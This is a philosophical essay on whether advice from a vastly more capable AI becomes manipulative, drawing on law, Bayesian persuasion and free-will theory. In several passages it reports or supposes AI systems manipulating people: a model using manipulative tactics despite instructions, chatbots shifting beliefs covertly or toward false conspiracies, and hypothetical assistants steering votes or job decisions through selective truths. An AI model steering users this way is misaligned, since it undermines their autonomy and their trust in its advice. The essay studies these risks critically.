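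Most personal advice would fall outside this article anyway. It covers agents that conclude contracts, which an AI discussing whether to resign does not do. It also excludes financial services, where bad advice can be very expensive. Other provisions are slightly more relevant. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026) notes that the recitals, the non-binding explanatory passages, extend the limits on personalised advertising to chatbot recommendations. Users could also switch off features that simulate a relationship to keep them talking. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks off switches leave too much to users, and reports that the Commission considered having attention-maximising features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly over concerns about disrupting business models.

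The Commission proposed to ban certain uses of digital asymmetry and to give regulators better ways of finding them, but it did not treat the asymmetry itself as a wrong. This is weak evidence about what is morally right, because legislators can have political reasons for such choices, but it matches the pattern in the law of undue influence.

### What protects people who ask an AI

The rules that apply most directly to a conversation about quitting a job are those developers write for their own models. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency, and it may appeal to emotion only if the appeal is accurate and relevant. As a test, the constitution says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable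 disclosing. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they may not have it manipulate users against the users' own interests.

OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in 2025, forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. It lists selective emphasis, psychological manipulation and the concealment of relevant facts as ways of steering. The rule covers an AI that opens with the woman's savings because it wants her to stay. It doesn't address an AI that has no agenda and merely knows that any opening will tip the decision.

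On paper, these rules are stricter than those most human advisers work under. No professional code tells a careers adviser to avoid every kind of influence she would be uncomfortable admitting to. But Arrow's physicians answered to licensing boards and courts as well as their own consciences, while an AI developer writes the rules, trains the model to follow them, judges how well the model does so, and can revise the rules at will. Instructions also do not guarantee good behaviour, since Google DeepMind's model used some manipulative tactics even when researchers had told it not to deceive anyone.

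Protection outside the companies is weaker. The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Nobody needs a licence to offer general advice through a chatbot. OpenAI tells users in its terms of use not to treat its models' output as a substitute for professional advice. A surgeon who gave a patient a similar notice would still owe that patient a duty of care.

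Commercial interests may also affect an AI's advice. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT and promised that they would not influence the answers. If the company keeps that promise, the advice is as independent as before, but users cannot verify this themselves.

Other safeguards are stronger for AI than for human advisers. A second opinion from another company's model costs almost nothing and takes a minute, whereas seeing a second cardiologist may take weeks. Different models are trained on much the same text, so they may share some biases, but a new conversation will probably open differently, which helps against the kind of steering in the job example. Switching assistants is also easy, at least until a user has shared years of history that she would have to explain again.

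AI advice is also unusually easy to inspect. An auditor can ask a model about the same job a thousand times, with and without a recruitment firm as sponsor, and count how often it recommends resigning. Nobody can test a physician this way, by presenting the same patient repeatedly and changing only which drug company paid for her last conference. Such audits protect people only if the model behaves in them as it does with real users, and if someone other than the developer can carry them out. Orders under Article 34 could eventually give outsiders in Europe some of the access they need, though only for commercial practices and only once a court or authority had begun investigating.

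## When a difference of degree becomes a difference of kind

Premise (5) of the ordinariness objection, as reworded, is that if something does not make advice manipulative, more of it never will. This is false as a general rule about quantities, because more of a harmless thing is often harmful. This can happen in at least three ways.

A difference of degree can become a difference of kind when a quantity crosses a threshold. An adult can safely take two paracetamol tablets, but thirty can destroy the liver. The liver turns a small part of each dose into a poisonous by-product, which it neutralises with glutathione. When the glutathione runs low, the by-product starts to kill liver cells.

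Harmless acts can also add up to harm. The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every villager instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry.

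Finally, a small amount may be harmless only because of some background condition that a larger amount, or a new technique, removes. The biologist T. H. Huxley argued in 1883 that, with the fishing methods of his day, probably all the great sea fisheries were inexhaustible. Allowing unlimited cod fishing was sensible while nobody could catch very much. A century later trawlers could catch far more, and in 1992 Canada had to close its northern cod fishery.

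These examples refute (5) as a general rule, but they don't show that it fails for advice. In each example, something explains why a difference of degree becomes a difference of kind, such as the liver running out of glutathione. Critics who think a vast gap in capability is different in kind from a modest one need a similar explanation.

### Blurred boundaries

A defender of (5) might ask where the line is. If a physician doesn't manipulate her patient merely by being slightly better at predicting him than he is at predicting her, then being very slightly better still doesn't seem to make her manipulative either. The same seems true of each further small increase, and enough of them would give her as large an advantage as the AI has.

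In the ancient paradox of the heap, taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to turn it into something else, so by the same reasoning a single grain is a heap. Almost all philosophers agree that this reasoning goes wrong, though they disagree about where. Edmund Burke wrote in 1770 that nobody can draw a line between day and night, although light and darkness are easy enough to tell apart.

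The paradox doesn't help the critics of AI advice either. People know that night differs from day because they have seen both. To show that a vast gap differs in kind from a small one, critics need a clear case in which an honest adviser manipulates someone and only the vastness of the gap can explain it. Without such a case, we can't tell whether the boundary is blurred or doesn't exist.

### *Carpenter v. United States*

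American judges have argued over a similar question about police surveillance. In *Carpenter v. United States*, the US Supreme Court (2018) heard an appeal from Timothy Carpenter, who had been convicted of a string of armed robberies. The FBI had obtained phone company records showing which antennas his phone had connected to. The records contained 12,898 location points, about 101 per day. The FBI had a court order but not a warrant, which would have required stronger evidence.

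The government's defence resembled the ordinariness objection. In the 1970s the Court had decided that the police don't need a warrant to get a customer's bank records or a list of the phone numbers he has dialled, because he has shared this information with a company. In 1983 it had let officers use a radio beeper to follow a car. The government argued that phone location records were just more business records of the same kind.

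The Court disagreed, by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts called the records a "qualitatively different category". Following a suspect for weeks had once been so difficult and expensive that the police rarely did it, and people had come to rely on that. Now officers could reconstruct his movements going back as far as five years, at almost no cost. They didn't have to decide in advance whom to follow, because the companies recorded the location of everyone with a phone. Roberts contrasted the phone companies with a nosy neighbour, who is not always alert and forgets most of what he sees. He added that people don't really choose to share their location, since they can hardly take part in modern life without a phone.

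An officer who looks up one trip in the records may learn no more than one who tails a car for an afternoon. But according to this argument, the old rule was tolerable partly because tailing cars takes so much time, and the records removed that limit.

#### The dissents

Each of the four dissenters wrote an opinion. Justice Anthony Kennedy complained that the majority had drawn an arbitrary line, because it held that seven days of records were enough to require a warrant but would not say whether six were. Justice Neil Gorsuch asked why seven days and not ten, three or one. Justice Samuel Alito (2018), in *Carpenter v. United States*, found no limiting principle in the decision and predicted a "blizzard of litigation". He thought legislators were better placed to write rules for such fast-changing technology.

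The lack of a clear line is a real defect in a legal rule, because officers need to know when to get a warrant. But it doesn't show that a week of someone's movements is the same kind of thing as a list of phone numbers. Legislators also draw somewhat arbitrary lines, such as a voting age of 18, without assuming that people suddenly acquire political judgment at that age.

Kennedy had a better argument, that there was no difference in kind. Banks and credit card companies also keep comprehensive records that the police can search cheaply and long afterwards, and people can hardly live without a bank account either. He thought such records revealed more than location did, because purchases can show which clinic someone visits or which causes they support. Carpenter's phone records often placed him only within an area of a dozen to several hundred city blocks. If Kennedy was right, the majority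 had treated something the law already allowed as if it were new. A defender of (5) would similarly have to argue that whatever troubles people about a very capable AI is already present in advice they accept.

Gorsuch, by contrast, blamed the decisions of the 1970s, which he thought had been wrong from the start. He found it hard to believe that the government could read all of someone's emails without a warrant just because Google stored them. Critics of AI advice could similarly argue that it was always objectionable for a physician to quote the survival rate for its effect on a frightened patient, and that people put up with it because physicians could do little harm that way. On this view, AI advice differs only in degree, and the ordinary cases are worse than they seemed.

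#### Two hours of data

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court considered shorter periods. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, the police obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of the building. They began with 19 phones and ended with three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that the two hours of data it received were too little to count as a search under the Constitution.

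The Court rejected the idea that an intrusion must reach a certain size to count as a search. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the home. The Court thought the danger came from the government's access to a database of everyone's movements, from which it could pick any hours it liked. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion also argued that the difficulty of drawing a line counted against the government's position. If the limit were six hours, she asked, could an officer request the records for a morning and then, after skipping half an hour, request the afternoon?

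So the Court based the difference in kind on what the police were able to look up, regardless of how much they actually took. If the same reasoning applied to advice, an adviser with an extraordinary ability to influence people might raise a concern even when it was only recommending a restaurant.

But the Court decided only that the police had carried out a search, which the Constitution allows if it is reasonable. It left the lower court to decide whether this one was, and did not hold that the police had wronged Chatrie. Because their conduct counted as a search, the police had to justify it as reasonable. An adviser's greater capability could similarly create a need for stronger safeguards without making its advice manipulative.

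The analogy has limits, since the constitutional rule restrains governments and people don't ask the police to track them. But it suggests a useful test of (5), which is to identify what kept the smaller gap tolerable and check whether it is still present when the gap grows.

### Differences that stop counting

Some differences of degree have no moral importance above a minimum. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls used the term "range property" for a property that things have equally if they fall within some range. In his example, all points inside a circle are equally inside it, even though some are nearer the centre. Rawls thought human equality was based on a property like this. In his view, anyone with at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good has a full claim to justice, and having more of these capacities does not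 give someone a greater claim.

The right to make one's own medical decisions seems to work the same way. A patient who understands what an operation involves may refuse it, and a professor of surgery with the same illness has no stronger right to refuse.

This pattern favours the ordinariness objection. Suppose someone is a fit recipient of honest advice as long as they can understand the reasons and weigh them. The woman at the insurance company can do that, and she doesn't lose the ability when a more capable adviser comes along. She would then still be able to decide for herself, however large the gap between them grew.

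In a 1979 article on paternalism towards people with mild intellectual disabilities, the philosopher Daniel Wikler argued that if people of average intelligence may overrule this group because they have better judgment, highly gifted people could apparently overrule the average on the same grounds. One answer is that competence is a threshold, and most people are above it because they can manage the tasks of ordinary life. But a society partly determines how hard those tasks are. If the gifted redesigned contracts, taxes and banking to suit themselves, many people who are now competent might fall below the threshold.

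A large gap could therefore matter indirectly. If AI systems began to write employment contracts that only other AI systems could follow, the woman might be unable to weigh the reasons for leaving her job, even though her own abilities hadn't changed. But she would have this problem before she asked for any advice, and an AI that explained the contract to her would reduce the problem.

### Chess engines and weather forecasts

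Chess shows how large a knowledge gap can become without anyone being able to complain of manipulation. Players have numerical ratings, and when one player's rating is D points below another's, the standard formula predicts the weaker player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A chess player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score about 1.7 points in a hundred games. The best engines are probably at least that far ahead of the best human players, although the comparison is rough because engines and humans rarely play each other for ratings.

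A grandmaster who consults an engine may get a move that neither she nor any other human can explain. She may play it anyway, and nobody would say the engine had manipulated her. An ordinary engine chooses a move for its effect on the game. It has no information about who is asking and would recommend the same move to a beginner. The engine is far better at chess than she is, but it does not predict how she will respond to its advice.

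Weather forecasts are similar. Few people could follow the calculations behind an 80% chance of rain, and a farmer who will cancel the harvest gets the same forecast as a commuter who will take an umbrella.

If a larger gap in capability becomes a difference in kind, it can't be only because the knowledge gap is larger. Leaving aside an adviser that can reliably determine what someone decides, critics could point to advice that nobody can check, a gap that never closes, or a single adviser speaking to millions of people.

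### When nobody can check the advice

A patient can't check what his cardiologist tells him, but another cardiologist can. If an AI became better than every cardiologist, no cardiologist could check its advice, and asking several might not help. This looks like a plausible threshold for a difference of kind, because it separates the AI from all familiar advisers.

However, people can often check advice they couldn't have produced themselves. Finding two large prime numbers that multiply to give a certain 200-digit number is very hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply them to check an answer. Similarly, people can check weather forecasts without understanding the atmosphere, by counting how often it rains. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reported that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it had rained only about 5% of the time. The forecasters had been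 exaggerating small chances of rain because viewers mind unexpected rain more than an unexpected dry day.

Personal advice is harder to check this way, because the woman at the insurance company can't both resign and stay. Researchers can still learn something about averages. The economist Steven Levitt invited people who were torn over a major decision, such as whether to quit a job, to let a coin toss on a website decide. The website recorded more than 20,000 tosses. People whose toss came up in favor of a change were more likely to make one, and six months later they reported being happier than those whose toss came up against it. An auditor could test an AI's career advice with a similar experiment, though the results would be little help in judging whether this particular woman should have stayed.

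The threshold depends on how the adviser compares with the best available means of checking its advice. That comparison can change while the gap between adviser and user stays the same. A ship's doctor has the same advantage over her patient at sea as in port, but at sea the patient has nobody else to ask. Conversely, even if an AI were far more capable than any human, an equally capable AI from a rival company might readily point out its mistakes.

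Crossing this threshold doesn't turn honest advice into manipulation. The ship's doctor can explain the risks of an operation as fairly at sea as on land. She would be wrong, though, to invite more trust than her patient has grounds to give, for instance by sounding certain when she is guessing. Manipulation is also easier to get away with when nobody can check the advice. That is a good reason to be wary of such advice, but it isn't evidence that the adviser is manipulating anyone.

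### A gap that never closes

Children catch up with their parents, whereas the gap between people and AI may never close and may keep growing. Alexis de Tocqueville feared something like this from democratic governments. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined a mild and watchful power that looks after its citizens' pleasures and manages their affairs. He wrote that it would resemble a parent's authority if it aimed to prepare people for adulthood, but it tries to keep them in permanent childhood.

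A gap's permanence is separate from its size. A father's advantage over his four-year-old is the same today whether or not she will one day catch up with him. Permanent gaps also aren't unusual, since most patients will never know as much about the heart as their cardiologists do.

A closer comparison is the relationship between an adult with a severe intellectual disability and the people who support him. They may always understand his finances better than he does, predict him better than he predicts them, and control much of his daily life. Some carers manipulate the people they look after. But a carer who patiently uses photographs to explain two flats to him, and takes him to see both, isn't manipulating him, even though the gap in capability between them will never close.

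Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) addresses this kind of relationship by requiring states to give disabled people the support they need to exercise their legal capacity. It also requires safeguards to ensure that such measures respect the person's will and preferences, are free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, apply for the shortest time possible, and undergo regular independent review. The Convention requires continuing checks because the gap might not close.

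A permanent gap therefore changes what an adviser owes people over time. A parent can justify making some decisions for a child because she will soon be able to make them herself, but an AI adviser could never say this about people who had fallen permanently behind it. If it encouraged them to bring it every decision until they lost the habit of judging for themselves, it would wrong them in the way Tocqueville described, even if it never manipulated them on any single occasion. The fault would lie in how it used the gap, since it could have helped them think for themselves instead.

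### One adviser and millions of listeners

A physician may advise thousands of people in her career, while a single AI model can advise millions in a day. The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar have examined what changes at this scale. They wrote mainly about targeted advertising, recommendation systems and news feeds, which use AI to collect and analyse data about people and then to target attempts to change their behaviour. They call this "Automated Influence".

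#### Why the individual wrong is usually modest

Benn and Lazar count influence as manipulative if it changes people's behaviour by undermining their ability to make decisions, for example by exploiting their emotions or mental shortcuts. The influence need not be hidden. They think manipulation wrongs people by overriding their autonomy and treating them as inferiors.

Some targeted advertising fits this description. A company might advertise the same product to two people with different messages, each aimed at a weakness in how that person makes decisions. They might resist if they knew about each other's messages, which also counts against the practice. But ordinary advertisers exploit mental shortcuts too, and most targeting only shows products to people who may want them.

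Benn and Lazar think manipulation is more serious when it is more likely to succeed and when it leads people to make a much worse choice than they would have made otherwise. Online advertising is usually less serious by both measures, because it rarely changes what a given person does and people seem harder to sway when more is at stake. However, they think people have been seriously manipulated when what algorithms showed them has changed their whole view of the world.

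*Measuring Automated Influence* (Susser and Grimaldi, 2021) describes a prominent experiment in which advertisements matched to people's psychological traits were nearly 50% more effective than generic ones. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw the matched advertisements bought anything, but the campaign reached more than 3.5 million people, and Susser and Grimaldi point out that 1% of millions is a lot.

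Benn and Lazar also argue that an attempt at manipulation shows less disrespect when it is unlikely to work than when it is almost sure to. They think a failed attempt is not much less wrong than a successful one with the same odds. So if an unlikely attempt that happened to succeed wronged its victim as much as an almost certain one would have, everyone who ignored a manipulative advertisement would have nearly as strong a complaint as someone whom a manipulator had controlled with near certainty, which is hard to believe.

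This argument depends on the claim that failure makes little difference to how wrong an attempt is. Someone who thinks results matter a great deal could reject that claim and say that the few people an advertisement does sway have a serious complaint, even though it was unlikely to sway them.

#### Stochastic manipulation

Benn and Lazar worry more about "stochastic manipulation", by which they mean influence that has only a small chance of changing what any one person does but predictably changes what a large group does.

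Imagine an election with 10 million voters, of whom 5,040,000 intend to vote for Brown and 4,960,000 for Green. Brown is ahead by 80,000. All the voters use the same AI assistant, which slants its answers towards Green so slightly that each Brown supporter has a 2% chance of switching.

The expected number of switchers is 2% of 5,040,000, or 100,800, which is about one voter in a hundred. Each switcher takes a vote from Brown and gives one to Green, so the margin moves by twice that, or 201,600, and Green now wins by 121,600 votes.

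Any particular Brown supporter would have a 98% chance of staying loyal. If the voters decided independently, the standard deviation of the number who switched would be the square root of 5,040,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 314, so the number would fall within about 620 of the expected figure 19 times out of 20. Whoever controlled the assistant could be practically certain of the result without being able to predict which voters would switch.

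Real elections are less predictable because voters talk to each other, Brown's campaign would respond, and not everyone would use the same assistant. But if only half of the voters on each side used it, about 50,400 people would switch and Green would still win by 20,800. Kalla's covert chatbot produced a shift at least as large, although he measured opinions about a policy, not votes.

A human canvasser with the same 2% success rate who spoke to 10,000 Brown supporters would win over about 200 of them. Her advantage over each voter could be the same as the assistant's. To match its total, a campaign would need about 500 canvassers like her, and some of them might refuse to slant what they said or might tell a journalist about it. The difference is that one decision about the assistant's answers affects every conversation it has.

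Scale can matter even without a gap in capability. Candidates sometimes gain a few votes from being listed first on the ballot, so Ohio rotates the order of names between precincts. A printer who put the same candidate first on every ballot might swing a close election, even if he understood the voters no better than they understood him.

#### Power without permission

Benn and Lazar don't think stochastic manipulation gravely wrongs most of the individuals it reaches, so they locate the main wrong in the unauthorised power these systems give a few people over whole populations. It would be objectionable for a small group to be able to decide an election this way even if the better candidate won.

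They add that such power damages democracy even when it doesn't work very well. They compare the situation to a country where an unknown number of citizens may be robots that a central controller can reprogram at any time. People there would find it hard to argue in good faith, even if there were hardly any robots. Technology companies make this worse because they know how effective their methods are, while everyone else has to guess.

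Benn and Lazar argue that an individual customer's agreement, the usual justification for a company's power over her, can't authorise effects on everyone else. A shopper may be better off each time she follows Amazon's suggestion to buy a product with a Prime badge, but millions of such purchases help drive Amazon's competitors out of business. No shopper chose that result or could have prevented it alone.

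Benn and Lazar are not optimistic about a remedy. Someone would have to set common standards for these systems, which takes a great deal of power. The companies could do it but have no right to so much control, and governments that took over the job would gain a dangerous amount of access to people's lives. Benn and Lazar conclude that societies still need to find a legitimate way to govern these systems collectively.

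Benn and Lazar leave open how seriously personal advice would affect individuals. People ignore most advertisements, but they ask an assistant for its opinion, sometimes about decisions as important as leaving a job. Both features that Benn and Lazar use to measure how serious manipulation is could therefore be greater for advice than for advertising. Their argument about power applies even if the assistant is honest and has no agenda, because a habit in how it gives advice can influence a population as effectively as a deliberate plan.

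According to Anthropic's figures, roughly 15,600 of every million conversations with Claude are requests for personal guidance about work. Suppose the model tended to begin its replies with the risks to people's savings, and this led one in a hundred of these people to stay in a job they would otherwise have left. That would be about 156 people per million conversations, and many thousands over a year of heavy use. If the model wasn't trying to keep them in their jobs and described the choice accurately to each of them, it might not have manipulated anyone. The developer would still have affected the labour market without anyone's permission, and perhaps without noticing. It could reduce the effect by varying the openings at random, much as Ohio varies the order of candidates' names, without changing how much information the model has about its users.

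## When an adviser can choose the outcome by choosing what to say

Unlike a chess engine, the AI in the job example can foresee which decision each of its answers will produce. This gives it predictive control, the ability to bring about a chosen decision in another person by foreseeing the effect of each thing one might say. Predictive control is the hardest case for premise (4), the claim that a far more capable AI differs from a physician or a teacher only in the size of the capability gap. No model in the experiments on predicting individuals came close to this, but an adviser that had predictive control might be doing something that human advisers don't do.

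### Ten true considerations

An adviser can steer someone without lying and without much foresight. Suppose exactly ten considerations bear on whether the woman at the insurance company should resign, five on each side. All ten are true, equally strong and independent of each other. Each point in favour doubles the odds that resigning is better for her, and each point against halves them. She starts at even odds, or 50%. After she has heard f points in favour and a points against, her odds are

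2^(f − a) to 1

If she hears all ten, she is back at 50%. But if the adviser mentions only three points in favour, and she takes them as a fair sample of all the points, she moves to 8 to 1, or about 89%. Three points against would take her down to 11%. By choosing how many points to mention from each side, the adviser can put her at any of eleven levels of confidence between 3% and 97%. An adviser who picked three of the ten at random would get three in favour only one time in twelve.

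Now suppose she knows that the adviser wants her to resign and has picked its points to persuade her. Almost any job gives someone three good reasons to leave, so she would have heard three whether or not resigning was a good idea. Hearing them should not move her from 50%, even though they are just as true as before.

People often fail to make this correction. Enke, in *What You See Is All There Is*, found that a substantial fraction of participants considered only the information in front of them and treated its average as the average of all the information. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), senders chose what to disclose to receivers. They disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected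 receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Ordinary people can therefore predict each other's reactions well enough to steer each other this way.

A language model can also change what people believe by choosing what to say. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. When the model argued for a theory and was free to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, belief still rose by 4.6 points. About 6% of its checkable claims in that condition were false, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of selecting true statements, but they probably caused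 some of the rise.

The same instruction hardly weakened the model's arguments against the theories, which lowered belief by 12.9 points without it and 11.0 with it. Being limited to the truth is a bigger handicap for someone defending a falsehood, because fewer true facts support it. That is less reassuring about personal decisions, where each side may have five good points. Participants were also poor at noticing that the model was arguing an assigned side. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, they rated it about equally unbiased whichever side it took.

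Persuaders who are free to lie seldom rely on selection alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which compared human and AI persuaders, only 51 of 3,563 conversations (1.4%) contained misleading statements but no false ones. An adviser that never lies has fewer options, but it can still choose which facts to present. Misleading statements are harder to identify than false ones, and in one of the study's analyses they were associated with success even after the researchers accounted for other tactics.

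### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that even a perfectly rational listener who knows all about an adviser's selection of what to say can be swayed by it.

In their example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant and wants to get it right. Before hearing any evidence, she thinks there is a 30% chance that he is guilty, and she will convict if that rises to 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena, but he must report the full result honestly. The judge knows which investigation he chose and that he wanted it to produce as many convictions as possible.

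If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he uncovers the whole truth every time, she convicts 30% of defendants. He does best with something in between, an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three out of every seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| Defendants | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
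|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts in a tie, but the prosecutor could break the tie by incriminating slightly fewer innocent people.) The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

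She makes the right decision about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, so she is right 70% of the time. She would also have been right 70% of the time if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. He has gained a great deal from his investigation, while she is no better or worse off.

The prosecutor can't get more than 60% of defendants convicted. A rational judge's estimates of guilt must average out to the 30% she started with. If she convicts a share c of defendants, and is at least 50% sure each time, then 0.5 × c can't be more than 0.3, so c can't be more than 0.6. Even a prosecutor who could predict her every thought would face the same limit.

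The limit disappears if she is wrong about his method. Suppose she believes that his investigation incriminates only the guilty, but he has designed it to incriminate everybody. She then convicts all 100 defendants, though only 30 are guilty, even though she reasons just as well as before. Over many trials she would notice that the investigation never cleared anyone. Someone who asks an AI only once whether to leave her job can't notice a pattern like this.

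A rational listener who knows how an adviser selects information can't, on average, end up worse off than if she had heard nothing. In court, the law helps give listeners that knowledge. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, notes that American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, as the Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* in 1963. He also describes a school that improves its students' job prospects by awarding only coarse grades, which can work even when employers fully understand the grading policy.

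### When a gap hides the method

A listener can be wrong about an adviser's method because she misjudges what the adviser wants. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) analyses this kind of mistake in settings such as corporate consulting, where the consultant's and client's interests only sometimes coincide. A client who overestimates how often they coincide is easier to persuade and does worse as a result, while one who underestimates it does better at the consultant's expense. This kind of mistake has little to do with the adviser's capability, since people can misjudge the motives of an unskilled salesman and can understand those of a brilliant one.

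A capability gap matters more when the listener doesn't know how much the adviser had to choose from. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies an expert who carries out one public experiment and can then run others in private, disclosing only the results that suit him. Drug companies can do something similar with unregistered trials after a drug's approval. If the listener knows that at most four more experiments are possible, the expert can prove he is hiding nothing by running four, even uninformative ones, and disclosing them all, but he can't prove this if she doesn't know the maximum.

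Dai and colleagues show that a listener's suspicion can reduce the expert's influence. This happens when she is uncertain enough about how many experiments he can run and he would gain from disclosing selectively.

The result suggests a problem for AI advice. If a careers adviser has spent an hour on the woman's case and lists ten considerations, she can be fairly confident that he hasn't thought of many more. An AI might have considered ten or four hundred, so she can infer little from a list of ten about what it left out, and the more capable the AI is, the less she can infer. A sensible user will therefore discount even an honest AI's advice for omissions it hasn't made.

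She may also be unable to correct for a selection she knows about. With the ten considerations, she could protect herself by refusing to move from 50%, but wording and order are harder to correct for. If she learns that the AI deliberately began with her poor sleep, she still can't correct for that, because she doesn't know what she would have thought if it had begun with her savings. She would have the same problem with a friend who chose his opening for its effect, but he would be much worse at choosing it.

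A large gap therefore tends to remove the protection the judge had, which counts against (4). Patients know roughly how a surgeon's advice is likely to be slanted, while people who consult a vastly more capable AI may have no idea. But the gap doesn't necessarily cause this difference. A developer could publish the rule its model uses to select and order what it tells people without making the model less capable. And a human stranger with hidden motives leaves people just as ignorant of his method without being unusually capable.

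### The source of a decision

Critics could say that even if the woman knew exactly how the AI chose its words, the decision might still be the AI's and not hers. Philosophers of free will have tried to work out when someone's decision has its source in another person.

In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias discuss two men in a universe where earlier events determine all later ones. Danny finds a wallet on an empty street, thinks about returning it and decides to keep the money. Manny does the same, but a goddess named Diana planned his theft thirty years earlier. She arranged the atoms of the zygote he grew from because she had calculated that it would develop into a man who would steal this wallet. Many people think Manny isn't free or responsible. Some philosophers conclude that Danny isn't either, since earlier events determined his decision just as completely.

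Deery and Nahmias had replied in an earlier paper that Danny is the causal source of his theft and Manny isn't. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, quote their definition. An event's causal source is whichever of its causes has the strongest "causal invariance relation" to it. One cause has a stronger relation than another if it meets two conditions:

1. If the background circumstances stay the same, it predicts what will happen under a wider range of changes to the cause itself.
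2. It predicts what will happen across a wider range of changes in the background circumstances.

Tierney and Glick call the first condition reliability and the second stability. Danny's and Manny's cases differ in stability. Danny's decision is a fairly stable cause of his theft, because he would have taken the money in rain or snow, though not in front of a police officer. Diana's plan is a more stable cause of Manny's theft. In *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, Torek retells an example in which an exciting phone call from a sister would distract an ordinary man from the wallet. Diana would have foreseen the call and arranged for Manny to turn off his phone earlier that day. Because she adjusts for such disturbances, her intention predicts the theft in more circumstances than Manny's own decision does.

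Deery and Nahmias's account can be applied to advice, although they were not writing about it. Suppose an AI intends the woman at the insurance company to resign, and talks to her every evening for a week. During that week her manager might offer her a raise, her sister might urge her to stay, or she might sleep well three nights running. Suppose there are ten such possible events, and that without the AI she would still resign in four of the ten cases. An AI that was moderately good at finding the right reply to each event might raise this to six, and a better one to nine. At nine, the AI's intention would predict whether she resigns better than how she was leaning on Monday. As an adviser gets better at compensating for such events, its intention may come to explain a person's choice better than the person's own deliberation does, even if they deliberate all week.

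The teacher in the scholarship example doesn't adjust her advice to secure a particular outcome. If the student's work had been poor, the teacher would have said so, and the student would not have applied. If the student had decided to look after a sick parent instead of applying, the teacher would not have searched for a new argument. So the controlling AI differs from the teacher in more than foresight, because it changes what it says to keep the outcome the same.

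Premise (4) is therefore false of an AI that uses its foresight in this way. But this helps the critics less than they might hope, because the AI, unlike the teacher, has an aim. A cult recruiter who answers each of a student's doubts with a new argument has the same kind of aim, and he may be only slightly better at predicting her than she is at predicting him.

Deery and Nahmias also argue that nobody in a universe with our laws of physics could predict as well as Diana. Someone might line up 5,000 dominoes so that the last one switches on a sign after 500 seconds. As the first domino falls, a solar flare sends out radiation that reaches Earth just in time to disable the switch. Nobody on Earth could have known about the flare at the start, because information can't travel faster than light. This limit rules out certainty about a theft thirty years away, but not near certainty about what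 someone will decide within a week. An adviser that stays in the conversation also needs less foresight than Diana, since it can wait until the sister has called and then respond.

### The boss and the assassin

Tierney and Glick object that the more reliable cause and the more stable cause can be different people's decisions. In their example, a mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday evening. The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause of the murder, because she could have chosen many other methods and times, while the boss decided only whether to hire someone and whom. The boss's decision is the more stable cause, because a hired assassin will go ahead even if she has a cold or her favourite film is on television, and the boss can hire another if she fails.

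Tierney and Glick consider several ways to resolve the conflict. If the source must be the strongest cause on both conditions, neither the boss nor the assassin is the source, so neither is responsible for the murder, which is absurd. If one condition is enough, both are responsible, as most people would expect. But then Manny is also a source of his theft, because his decision causes it as reliably as Diana's does, and the difference between him and Danny disappears.

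Relying on one condition alone doesn't work either. If only reliability mattered, the assassin would be responsible and the boss would not, and if only stability mattered, it would be the other way around. Using stability alone could also excuse a distracted driver who crashes near a pothole, if the pothole predicts the crash across a wider range of circumstances than his distraction does. If being a source were instead a matter of degree, Manny's decision would score exactly as high as Danny's, because Diana's high score wouldn't lower Manny's.

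This is a convincing objection to using causal sources to decide who is responsible. Torek points out that responsibility usually multiplies when several people work towards the same goal. So even if the AI's intention were the more stable cause of the woman's resignation, she could still be fully responsible for it.

Stability is more useful for deciding where to intervene. Tierney and Glick accept that if the pothole was the most stable cause of the crash, filling it would have been the most effective way to prevent the crash, other things being equal. Similarly, if an AI's aim is the most stable cause of a thousand resignations, changing the AI will probably do more good than warning its users one at a time.

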